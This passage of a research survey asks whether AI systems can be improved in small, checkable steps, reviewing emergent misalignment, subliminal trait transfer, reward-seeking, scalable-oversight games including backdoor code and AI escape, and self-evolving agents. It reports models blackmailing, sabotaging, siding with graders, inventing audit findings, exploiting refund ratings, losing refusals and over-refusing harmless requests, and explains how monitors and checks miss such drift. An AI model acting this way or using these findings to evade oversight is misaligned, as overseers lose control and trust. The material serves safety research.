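Translation can also require new decisions about values. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an AI tries to make as much diamond as possible, and it defines diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. It treats a carbon atom as a basic object until it learns about protons and neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal does not settle whether it counts as carbon.

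The AI could ask its programmers, but then it has to find "programmers" in its new model, which is the same problem. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes stating goals as descriptions that an agent matches to objects in whatever model it learns. This helps with ordinary diamonds, but a description written before anyone knew about neutrons would not settle the carbon-14 case.

Arbital notes that an AI is likely to change how it represents things long before it discovers new physics. Suppose the assistant must ask before it deletes a file, and a redesigned version keeps all of a user's work in one continuously edited record. The new version has no files to delete, but it can destroy a month's work by rewriting a page without asking. Developers who chose the new format can see this and change the rule. If the assistant's internal concepts shifted during training instead, the developers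 might not know that the rule needed changing.

Harms says that a nearly corrigible network might need a different architecture to become fully corrigible, though no one has shown that networks have this limit. If so, developers would have to build an almost entirely new mind for a small improvement in behaviour. One reader replied that developers may not need such large changes, and that if they do, they must take care to end up with a corrigible system again. Another asked how developers could tell whether the new system was corrigible.

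### Christiano's reply

In the Arbital essay where he put the number of important improvements in the tens, Christiano also argued that developers could check them. If a change brings only a small benefit, the old version is almost as capable as the new one, so it can oversee the new one directly by listening to its arguments and judging its finished work. Changes with large benefits are harder to oversee, but there should be few of them, so developers can put a lot of effort into checking each one.

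Christiano thought the worst kind of error was unlikely because it would have to leave the AI working almost exactly as intended while changing what it pursued and making it hide the change. The error would also have to get past several different supervisory systems at once.

The lack of a path of small steps between some designs could even protect developers. Christiano suggested choosing designs that are far from deceptive ones, with only broken or obviously malicious versions in between. A series of checked steps could not cross that gap unnoticed. But this protection weakens if developers accept temporarily worse performance to reach better designs, because poor performance is then no longer a warning.

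Fallenstein's reply, *Trustworthy automated philosophy* (2014), accepted much of this. A chain of tens of improvements might work even if earlier versions could find and repair errors in later ones but not reliably prevent them. But developers would need good reason to believe that the first AI really pursued its assigned goals and would reason well about problems unlike any in its tests.

Fallenstein says that Yudkowsky at first thought an AI could demonstrate sound reasoning by proving fifty theorems that leading mathematicians found correct and insightful. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems does not test how an AI reinterprets a goal when its concepts change. It is also impossible to watch a hundred AIs improve themselves far beyond human level and count how many turned out well.

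Fallenstein also described Milawa, a program that checks mathematical proofs and can safely replace a central part of itself. Milawa starts with a small proof checker and can switch to a more powerful one after proving that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also have verified. A layer that Milawa cannot alter makes the switch. People could use such a layer to control an AI that helps with programming, but Fallenstein thought it unsuitable for an AI that acts in the world, because it would tie the AI to one architecture.

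### Carrying behaviour over to a new design

Christiano pointed out that old versions of a system can "literally watch their successors operate". For example, the old version could keep handling requests while the new one receives the same requests and only proposes actions. If the two agree on 9,970 out of 10,000 requests, people need to examine only the other 30.

Running the old and new versions side by side is a good way to find accidental changes in familiar work. It is less useful for a redesign that brings a large gain. If the old version handles 50 percent of 10,000 tasks correctly and the new one handles 80 percent, their results must differ on at least 3,000 tasks. These differences include the improvements the developers wanted, and the old version may be unable to judge many of them. The comparison also misses any flaw that both versions share.

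Developers can also train the new design to reproduce the old one's judgments, a method called distillation. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, used it to move from a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, to Mamba, which processes long texts more cheaply. Earlier attempts to train one directly on the other's outputs had lost much of the original performance, so they went through an intermediate design:

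1. They replaced the transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each word to others in the text, with a simpler linear version and trained it to match the original.
2. They set up the Mamba layers so that they initially gave the same output as the linear version, then trained the network further.

The final network had a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the transformer. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) It still did worse on some tasks that depend on recalling earlier parts of a text. This is direct evidence that developers can split at least one change of architecture into stages and measure the result of each. But the researchers had to replace the results in the paper's first version because an error had kept one component of the new design from training properly. Developers can evidently complete such a transfer without noticing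 that part of it has failed.

Distillation can work even when the two designs share little internal structure. *TILDE* (2026) transferred robot skills between architectures by matching only the robots' actions. The new network had about a quarter as many parameters as the old one. On three real-world tasks, it did better than a network of the same design trained on more than 200,000 recorded episodes.

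A network trained to copy the old version's judgments also copies its mistakes, and it may match the old version only in the kinds of situation that the training covered. It is also unlikely to become more capable than the old version until developers train it on something else. Distillation therefore gives developers a familiar starting point in the new design, but they still have to make the improvements.

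Some checks may also still work after a change of architecture. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that an internal signal for refusing harmful requests, found in a transformer, also controlled refusal in a network with a different architecture. The only difference was the best place to read the signal. But refusal is a fairly simple behaviour, and the result does not show that developers could find a system's long-term goals in the same way.

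### Changes that leave the output the same

Developers can guarantee that some redesigns won't change a system's behavior at first. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) showed in *Net2Net* how to enlarge a neural network without changing its output for any input.

Take a unit in the network that passes its output, h, to the next layer through a connection with a weight of 0.8. It contributes 0.8h. Now add a second unit with the same incoming weights. It also produces h, so the developers give each unit an outgoing weight of 0.4:

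0.4h + 0.4h = 0.8h

If h is 5, the contribution was 4 and is now 2 + 2. The equation holds for every h, so the larger network matches the old one on every input, including untested ones. If developers make k copies in total, they divide the weight by k.

Chen and colleagues could also add a layer that at first passes its input on unchanged, though this does not work with every type of unit. Later researchers have used the same principle in newer architectures. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) adds parts whose outgoing weights start at zero, so the parts do not affect the output until training changes those weights. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) widens language models by duplicating units. It also notes that stacking extra layers works well in practice, even though this does not preserve the output. OpenAI used similar methods to keep training OpenAI Five,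 a system that played the video game Dota 2, while changing the system's design.

The exact methods in *Net2Net* apply only to making a network wider or deeper. Chen and colleagues also tried a more general method that could in principle connect any two architectures, but it brought no significant advantage.

**Why the guarantee ends.** The enlarged network gives the same outputs as the old one, so it is no more capable. It improves only when training resumes, and training changes the weights that made their outputs match. Duplicated units that stayed identical would receive identical updates and keep acting as one unit. Developers therefore add a little noise to the weights, or use a training method with built-in randomness, so that the units can learn different things. Added noise makes the match only approximate even before training resumes.

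Suppose the original unit responded to requests to delete something, and its contribution of 4 made the assistant ask for permission. After more training, one copy still responds to requests to delete, and the other now responds to requests to send. The assistant may now ask before it sends a message, which is an improvement. But only one copy is active on a request to delete, so the contribution has fallen from 4 to 2, which may be too little to make the assistant ask. Training will reliably correct this only if it includes deletions where asking matters.

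An exact match at the start is also a poor predictor of how training will go. In *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, Unlu (2026) doubled the width of a small language model in several ways, two of which preserved the original's output exactly. After 128 more training steps, one of the two predicted text better when training included extra randomness, and the other did when it did not. Unlu did not test the models' goals.

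Function-preserving changes still make a redesign easier to check. Developers can prove that the change in structure leaves the system's outputs the same, then rerun the old tests after each short period of training, instead of having to check an entirely new system at the end. Like any other small-step method, this works only if a short round of training changes the system's goals slightly.

### Observations that would favour one side

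Developers could test the claim that some redesigns can't be reached through small changes by trying to rebuild known redesigns in stages. Repeated failure, even with temporary losses allowed, would support the claim, while successes such as the two-stage move to Mamba count against it. How much past progress came from a few large changes also matters, but it's possible that nobody tried to divide those changes into smaller ones.

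The claim about verification is harder to test, because both sides expect early steps to look safe. Soares said in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way. A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind. So might AI passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but Soares could not specify the thresholds. A superintelligence that arrived without a sharp left turn would settle the matter, but too late to be useful. Soares acknowledged that, on this view, most of the early evidence is already available, so sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late.

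A more informative experiment would give some redesigned models a hidden goal and test whether the old version, or checks carried over from it, could identify those models. If Christiano is right, detection will remain reliable while each successor is only slightly more capable than its overseer. If detection failed even then, small steps would offer much less protection than he expects. If it failed only when the gap was large, developers would learn roughly how large a step they could check. The results would be most useful if the hidden goals arose during training, because goals inserted by researchers may be easier to find.

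## Experiments on a single step

Researchers can train a model once and compare it before and after to test whether a short round of training changes its goals only slightly. They can also test whether a weaker system can judge a stronger one. In both kinds of experiment, researchers observe what a model does in test situations or read signals inside the network that accompany certain kinds of behaviour, so they don't measure goals directly.

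### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers that contained insecure code. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some with the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

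The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025). It did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material. The models given the teaching material learned much the same code, so the harm depended on what the examples implied about who wrote them.

The effect can also be rare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by Dickson on nine open models. Training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07 to 0.68 percent. At that rate, a developer who read 100 answers would have about an even chance of seeing no misaligned ones. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format.

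One explanation is that models learn to represent many kinds of character from the text they first train on, and that fine-tuning strengthens the bad ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature for a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model misbehave in up to 62 percent of its answers. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

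This would explain why training on a narrow subject can have wide effects. Strengthening a harmful character already in the model may take less change than teaching the model to be harmful only when it writes code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites research that found broad misalignment easier to produce than the narrow kind. Giordani favours another explanation, that fine-tuning wears away the earlier safety training. A developer would want to know which is right, because a strengthened harmful character leaves a definite signal to look for, while a general loss of safety training may not.

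Fine-tuning on a little harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse the misalignment. Developers can also keep insecure code out of their training data, but that may not be enough. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat for reward in real coding environments and then misbehaved on six other tests, including tests for sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

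### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model partly on an older one's output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that this can transfer traits that nobody could find in the data. They gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

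The transfer mostly failed when the two models came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters:

1. Let the student have weights w, and let the teacher have weights w + d, where d is a small change that gave it the trait.
2. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight.
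3. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd.
4. The part of this movement that lies along d is proportional to d·JᵀJd, which equals |Jd|² and so cannot be negative.

A small training step therefore either moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was, whatever the input is about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference in their outputs is no longer Jd, so the argument fails.

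Under the small-step proposal, if V1 starts from V0's weights and learns from V0's output, it will tend to inherit both V0's good traits and its hidden flaws, and inspecting the training data won't reveal the flaws. A redesign that starts from new weights inherits neither in this way.

### Training on ordinary tasks

The experiments with insecure code and owl-loving teachers were deliberately unusual. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied training closer to everyday development. They trained four small language models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, to solve mathematics problems or write programs, then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery and corrigibility.

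They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. With four models and 15 aspects, there were 60 results for each method:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, in either direction | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly changed | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Equivalent to the original, within 5 points | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
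| Undecided | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Under supervised fine-tuning, 28 results improved and 30 got worse, so averaging the gains and losses together would have shown little change. Some finer measures changed much more, by up to 67.6 points. All three clear changes under reinforcement learning occurred in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards but made up more facts.

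Elcock and colleagues also added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. As they strengthened it, the average change fell from 4.68 points to 2.29, and the number of clearly changed measures fell from 32 to 13 out of 112. The penalty also removed some of the improvements, as tying a model to any fixed reference point can. Their reinforcement learning used a similar penalty, which may account for part of its advantage.

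Stopping training early would probably not have prevented the changes, since much of the drift had happened by the time a model learned its task. In some runs, flattery rose early and then partly fell back, but the network's internal distance from the original kept growing, so the model had not simply returned to its earlier state.

This is moderately good news for the proposal. Useful training can leave most measured behaviour nearly unchanged, and the choice of method makes a large difference. But the tests of corrigibility and power-seeking mostly measure a model's stated preferences, which may not match what it does when it has tools and something to gain.

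### A change that reasoning conceals

Kaplan wanted to know how small a change in behaviour a test can reliably detect. He fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from 0% to 100%. He then tested whether each model would take more resources than its task needed, accept being stopped, and refuse harmful requests. To measure the noise, he also compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, where any difference would be due to chance.

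With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B changed gradually as the share of harmful advice rose, and measurements of its internal state changed with its behaviour. The small-step proposal depends on this pattern, in which a slightly worse step produces a slightly worse result that a careful check can detect.

In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, the internal readings also moved steadily, but the answers hardly changed until 90 percent of the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was apparently not hiding bad intentions behind good replies. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text also seemed to mask some of the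 change, roughly half as much as real reasoning did.

Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. A successor could therefore pass every test in its normal setting but misbehave in a cheaper one. The change would also be in place when the next round of training began.

### Why traits spread when nobody rewards them

Reinforcement learning makes some answers more likely and others less. Any trait that happens to be common in the favoured answers becomes more common too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, described this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that anyone can recognise from the answer alone, the equation is:

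change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, ω is the answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when s and ω tend to be high together.

Take the assistant that should ask before it deletes a file. Suppose it asks in half of its attempts, so s is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The reward counts only tasks finished on time, and asking takes time. If a training step multiplies the probability of the attempts that ask by 0.9 and the probability of the others by 1.1, then:

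Cov(ω, s) = average of ωs − (average of ω × average of s) = 0.45 − (1 × 0.5) = −0.05

The share of attempts that ask falls from 50 to 45 percent, though asking was not part of the reward. If all the attempts had asked, the share would have stayed the same, because there would have been no attempts that didn't ask to favor over the others.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change in how strongly wrong hints swayed the model.

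The equation is true by definition, so the match mainly shows that a sample of answers is enough for the estimate. The equation can't forecast a step, because nobody knows ω until the step has happened. A developer could still use it to check a candidate by sampling answers from the old version and computing how much more or less likely the candidate is to give them. However, a dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in the sample would not affect the estimate.

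Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, breaks such changes down into the training pressures that cause them. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggested the same. If a developer spreads 1,000 updates over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 100 updates, while the habit of pleasing the grader gets all 1,000. With 100 environments, each trick gets about 10 updates and the habit still gets 1,000.

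Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3 sided with their grader more than earlier versions did when they believed the grader and their users wanted different things. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

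### Alignment training that carries over

If narrow training can make a model broadly worse, it might also make one broadly better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a known failure in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of such misbehaviour after different kinds of training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

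| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

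The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The training data that least resembled the tests showed Claude advising a user who faced a dilemma. It worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and it gave the best result on a broader audit. Training on imitations of the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits. If a developer trains a model this way, a low misbehaviour score on the tests no longer shows that the model is safe elsewhere.

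In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, so further training does not always weaken alignment.

OpenAI had similar success with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic situations. Scores rose on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted despite attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspected their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which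 also had less room to improve.

Alignment training that generalizes broadly may be the exception. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers have found some training that generalizes well, but they found it by trying many variants and measuring the results. They can't yet predict from a set of examples how broadly training on it will affect a model's behaviour.

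### Which kind of "small" matters

A developer who wants each step to change an AI's goals only slightly must choose what to limit. The obvious options are the change to the weights, the amount of training data and the change in behaviour.

The size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to how much misalignment it causes. In 2025, Turner and colleagues, who created the harmful medical advice that Kaplan used, produced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter adds one column of numbers multiplied by one row to a table of weights, which is about the simplest edit possible. Size can still matter within a single experiment. Kaplan cites work by Gulati and Raval in which misalignment grew steadily with the size of the adapter.

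The amount of data is no better at predicting how much training will change a model. Three million tokens of advice did as much as 85 million tokens of examples, and insecure code had very different effects depending on how the request presented it. Even identical data can produce different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point, letting it choose its own rewards. The prompts came in the same order each time, but the 60 models all differed. Some claimed to have feelings, and one praised the universe. Zhong called it a toy project, and few developers would let a model grade itself with no criteria.

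Change in behaviour does better, as the penalty in Elcock and colleagues' experiment shows. The penalty uses KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible output:

KL = sum of P × ln(P / Q)

P is the new model's probability and Q the old one's. Developers average this divergence over many prompts, which can hide a large change in rare cases. Suppose the old assistant asks for confirmation before 99 percent of deletions and the new one before only 50 percent. For a deletion, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.6. If one request in 10,000 is a deletion, that adds only 0.00016 to the average. Suppose the old assistant also opened 50 percent of all its replies with "Hello" and the new one opens 55 percent that way. This adds 0.005, about 30 times as much. A limit on average divergence set between these two values would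 block the change in greetings but allow the change in deletions.

Readings from inside the network are the most promising measure so far. For traits such as power-seeking, Elcock and colleagues found the internal direction that separates answers showing the trait from neutral ones, and measured how far training moved the two groups together or apart. These shifts correlated with changes in behaviour, from 0.57 for coordinating with other AIs to 0.95 for power-seeking, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Kaplan's experiment, the internal readings showed a change that was not visible in the answers. But a developer has to choose in advance which traits to look for, so this method does not measure goals that nobody thought of.

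### Judging a stronger system

The check also needs a judge, and if each version is more capable than the last, the judge will usually be weaker than the candidate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by having up to 14 language models play four games in which an attacker tries to get past an overseer.

They scored the gap between players with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the attacker's rating in a game is D points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

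1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

At a difference of 400 points, the weaker side wins one match in 11. Each model received two ratings in each game, one as an attacker and one as an overseer. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted lines to the results to estimate how an overseer would do against an attacker of any given strength.

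| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures are low even though they assume the best number of intermediate steps, and the result for Debate is hardly better than a coin toss. But the tested models spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the estimates for 400 points are extrapolations. The models were also those available by early 2025, and they played the attacker because they were prompted to.

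In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but not noticeably better attackers. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no harder to spot than one from a weak model, so the result is less bad than it sounds.

### How many steps are best

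Engels and colleagues used these results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They asked how many steps to use for a given total gap. In the simplest case, a point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. Their formula for the chance that every check succeeds then becomes:

chance of success = [1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

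G is the total gap in general ability and n is the number of steps. A is the overseer's advantage, meaning how far its rating in the game exceeds the attacker's when both have the same general ability.

In one of their examples, the gap is 500 points and the overseer's advantage is 200. With a single step, the attacker is 500 − 200 = 300 points ahead, and the overseer wins 15.1 percent of the time. With two steps, each attacker is only 250 − 200 = 50 points ahead. The overseer wins each game 42.9 percent of the time, so its chance of winning both is 0.429², or 18.4 percent. With three steps, the overseer is slightly ahead in each game and wins 54.8 percent of the time, but it has to win all three, which lowers its chance to 16.4 percent. Two steps therefore give the overseer its best chance.

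The same calculation for other advantages gives:

| Overseer's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 200 points | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| 800 points | 84.9% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.2% |

If the overseer has no advantage, dividing the gap into steps lowers the chance of success. If its advantage is large, the best number of steps approaches G × ln 10 / 400, where G is the gap in points, or about 2.9 steps for a gap of 500. Using far more steps lowers the chance of success even with an advantage of 800 points, because an overseer equal to its attacker in general ability still loses one game in 101. With 100 steps across the same 500-point gap, the chance of success falls to about 36 percent.

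The formula treats the checks as independent, but Engels and colleagues noted that real checks may depend on one another in ways that make errors better or worse. It also assumes that a model that passes its check can be fully trusted to oversee the next. In the games, an overseer wins by catching an attacker, but developers who catch a misaligned model would still have to repair it or build another. They can, however, examine a real candidate many times, whereas these overseers got one game.

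### Improving the judge

The figures above suggest that improving the check helps far more than dividing the gap into smaller steps. With an advantage of 200 points, choosing the best number of steps raises the chance of success from 15.1 to 18.4 percent. Raising the advantage to 800 points increases the chance to more than 90 percent.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) trained strong models on the imperfect answers of weak ones and found that the strong models often did better than their teachers. It also made an early attempt at working in stages, using a chain in which each model taught a slightly larger one. The chain helped with chess puzzles, where a large gap between teacher and student had been a problem, but it helped little with language tasks and not at all with predicting which answers people prefer. The experiments covered only the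 easiest case, in which none of the models were trying to deceive anyone.

More recent work trains the model that does the checking. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models that carried hidden instructions to misbehave. Under their first rewards, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge choose the better of two investigations of the same model, and they included harmless models to discourage false alarms. After this training, Haiku matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall and scored higher on audit quality, 72.7 to 68.0.

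Haiku became better at auditing without first matching Opus's general capability. In Engels and colleagues' formula, that is a higher advantage. The auditor also worked when a model's hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning. But Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a set of harder test cases, where the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models trained to resist them.

Kaplan argues that a check for drift can use a weaker judge than a check for alignment, because it only has to detect a difference. Suppose a judge misses half of all harmful answers. If the true rate rises from 4 to 12 percent, the measured rate rises from 2 to 6 percent, which is too low but still shows the increase. The method fails if the judge can't detect any of the new harm, such as a flaw in a proof that is too advanced for it. It also fails if the candidate model detects the test and behaves well only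 during it. Kaplan looked for this in his two models and found no sign that it had affected the results, though he could not rule it out.

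## Experiments on many steps in sequence

A single round of training can look harmless but leave a small error that later rounds enlarge. To find out whether errors add up, researchers have to change one system repeatedly and keep testing it. Clymer and colleagues did this with ordinary fine-tuning and got inconclusive results. More recent experiments mostly follow agents that improve themselves by training on their own work, storing experience, building tools or rewriting their code.

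In most of these experiments, the system keeps changes that help it complete tasks. The researchers measure safety along the way but don't use the results to decide which changes to keep. The experiments therefore show how systems drift when changes aren't screened for safety, but they don't show whether a good check would stop the drift. In their survey of the field, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly found that research on systems that revise their own method of improvement focuses more on gains in capability than on whether the systems still respect their constraints.

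### Four ways for an agent to drift

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improved themselves by retraining their weights, storing memories, building tools and rearranging their workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer). They called the unintended harm that resulted "misevolution".

| What changed | Length | What the researchers measured | Result |
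|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 200 training steps | Safe responses to harmful requests | Gradual decline |
| Memory of programming tasks | 3 rounds | Refusals of requests for harmful code | Fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Memory of conversations with customers | 100 rounds | Unsafe responses to 10 test questions | Stable, then a sharp rise at round 60 |
| Tools | 2 tasks | Unsafe outcomes in the second task | 65.5% on average across eight models |
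| Workflow | 20 rounds | Refusals of requests for harmful code | Fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

In the experiment on weights, two small models wrote their own programming problems and trained on their attempts to solve them. The models became less safe even though the training material contained nothing openly harmful. The small-step proposal most needs to avoid this pattern, in which each step loses a little in the same direction. Comparing a model with the version ten steps earlier might not reveal the decline, but comparing it with the first version eventually would. Shao and colleagues tried to repair one self-trained model with a short round of safety training, but its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its rate before self-training.

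The customer-service agent changed in a single jump between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The change came from one stored conversation, which is about as small as a step can be, so limiting the size of each step would not have helped. However, the test had only 10 questions, so the measured rate could move only in increments of 10 points, which may make a gradual change look sudden.

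The workflow became less safe although the model inside it stayed the same, so a developer who checked only the model would have found no change. The original workflow asked the model for one answer, while the optimised one asked for three and combined them. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and because refusals have little detail, it usually chose a harmful answer over a refusal. If each attempt refused independently 36.3 percent of the time, and the system refused only when all three attempts did, it would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 percent, of requests. The measured rate was 5.6 percent.

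The tool experiment is weaker evidence of drift. An agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive file, and could save the tool it built. It then faced a similar task in which a malicious archive might overwrite system files. The failures may reflect poor security engineering more than any change in the agent's goals, and two tasks are too few to show whether flaws accumulate.

Shao and colleagues also offered agents software projects with hidden malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.28 percent of them, but it refused 69 percent when instructed to assess each project's safety first. It could evidently recognise much of the danger when told to look. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models, which accepted between 82 and 95 percent of the malicious projects. A safety reminder reduced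 Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance rate from 95 to 3 percent, but Kimi K2's only from 88 to 87 percent.

### Memories of harmless work

An agent can become less safe even if all its stored experience is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents did ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated home and stored short lessons from them. At each step of a new task, they looked up the three most relevant lessons. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks.

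All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than before. On one set of browser tasks, the rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 37 to 50 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 23 percent.

Zhao and colleagues read cases in which a stored lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to do a task but not when to stop. For example, an agent that has learned a routine for lighting a stove may follow it when lighting the stove would be dangerous. In a minority of cases, the lesson had only fixed a formatting error that used to prevent the agent from finishing the task, so the agent had become more competent rather than more willing to do harm.

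The
content of the lessons caused the damage, rather than the length they added to the prompt. The researchers tested this by replacing the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 percent of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 37 percent before it had stored any experience and 51 percent with lessons it had gathered as it worked. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents even less safe.

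When the agents kept learning as they worked, Zhao and colleagues tested them every 20 steps. Harmful behaviour rose quickly, levelled off and did not return to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further, so a developer who stopped testing when harmful behaviour levelled off would have missed the later decline.

Real agents also receive some harmful requests, and they can store their refusals as experience. Storing refusals limited the decline in safety, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests. Such an agent would score well on a check that counts only harmful actions, so developers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests.

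Liu and colleagues gave 11 models ready-made memories in which certain shortcuts had earned good feedback, then tested them on ten cases each from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, ten of the models responded unsafely in 90 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 10 percent without the memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded safely in all 40 cases, with or without the memories, so memories of rewarded shortcuts do not always make a model respond unsafely. A safety reminder had inconsistent effects. It reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100 percent to zero but left them at 100 percent in customer service.

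Experiments that give a model ready-made memories show how it reacts once it has learned a bad lesson, but not how often it would learn one in ordinary use. That frequency determines the risk over a long series of steps.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

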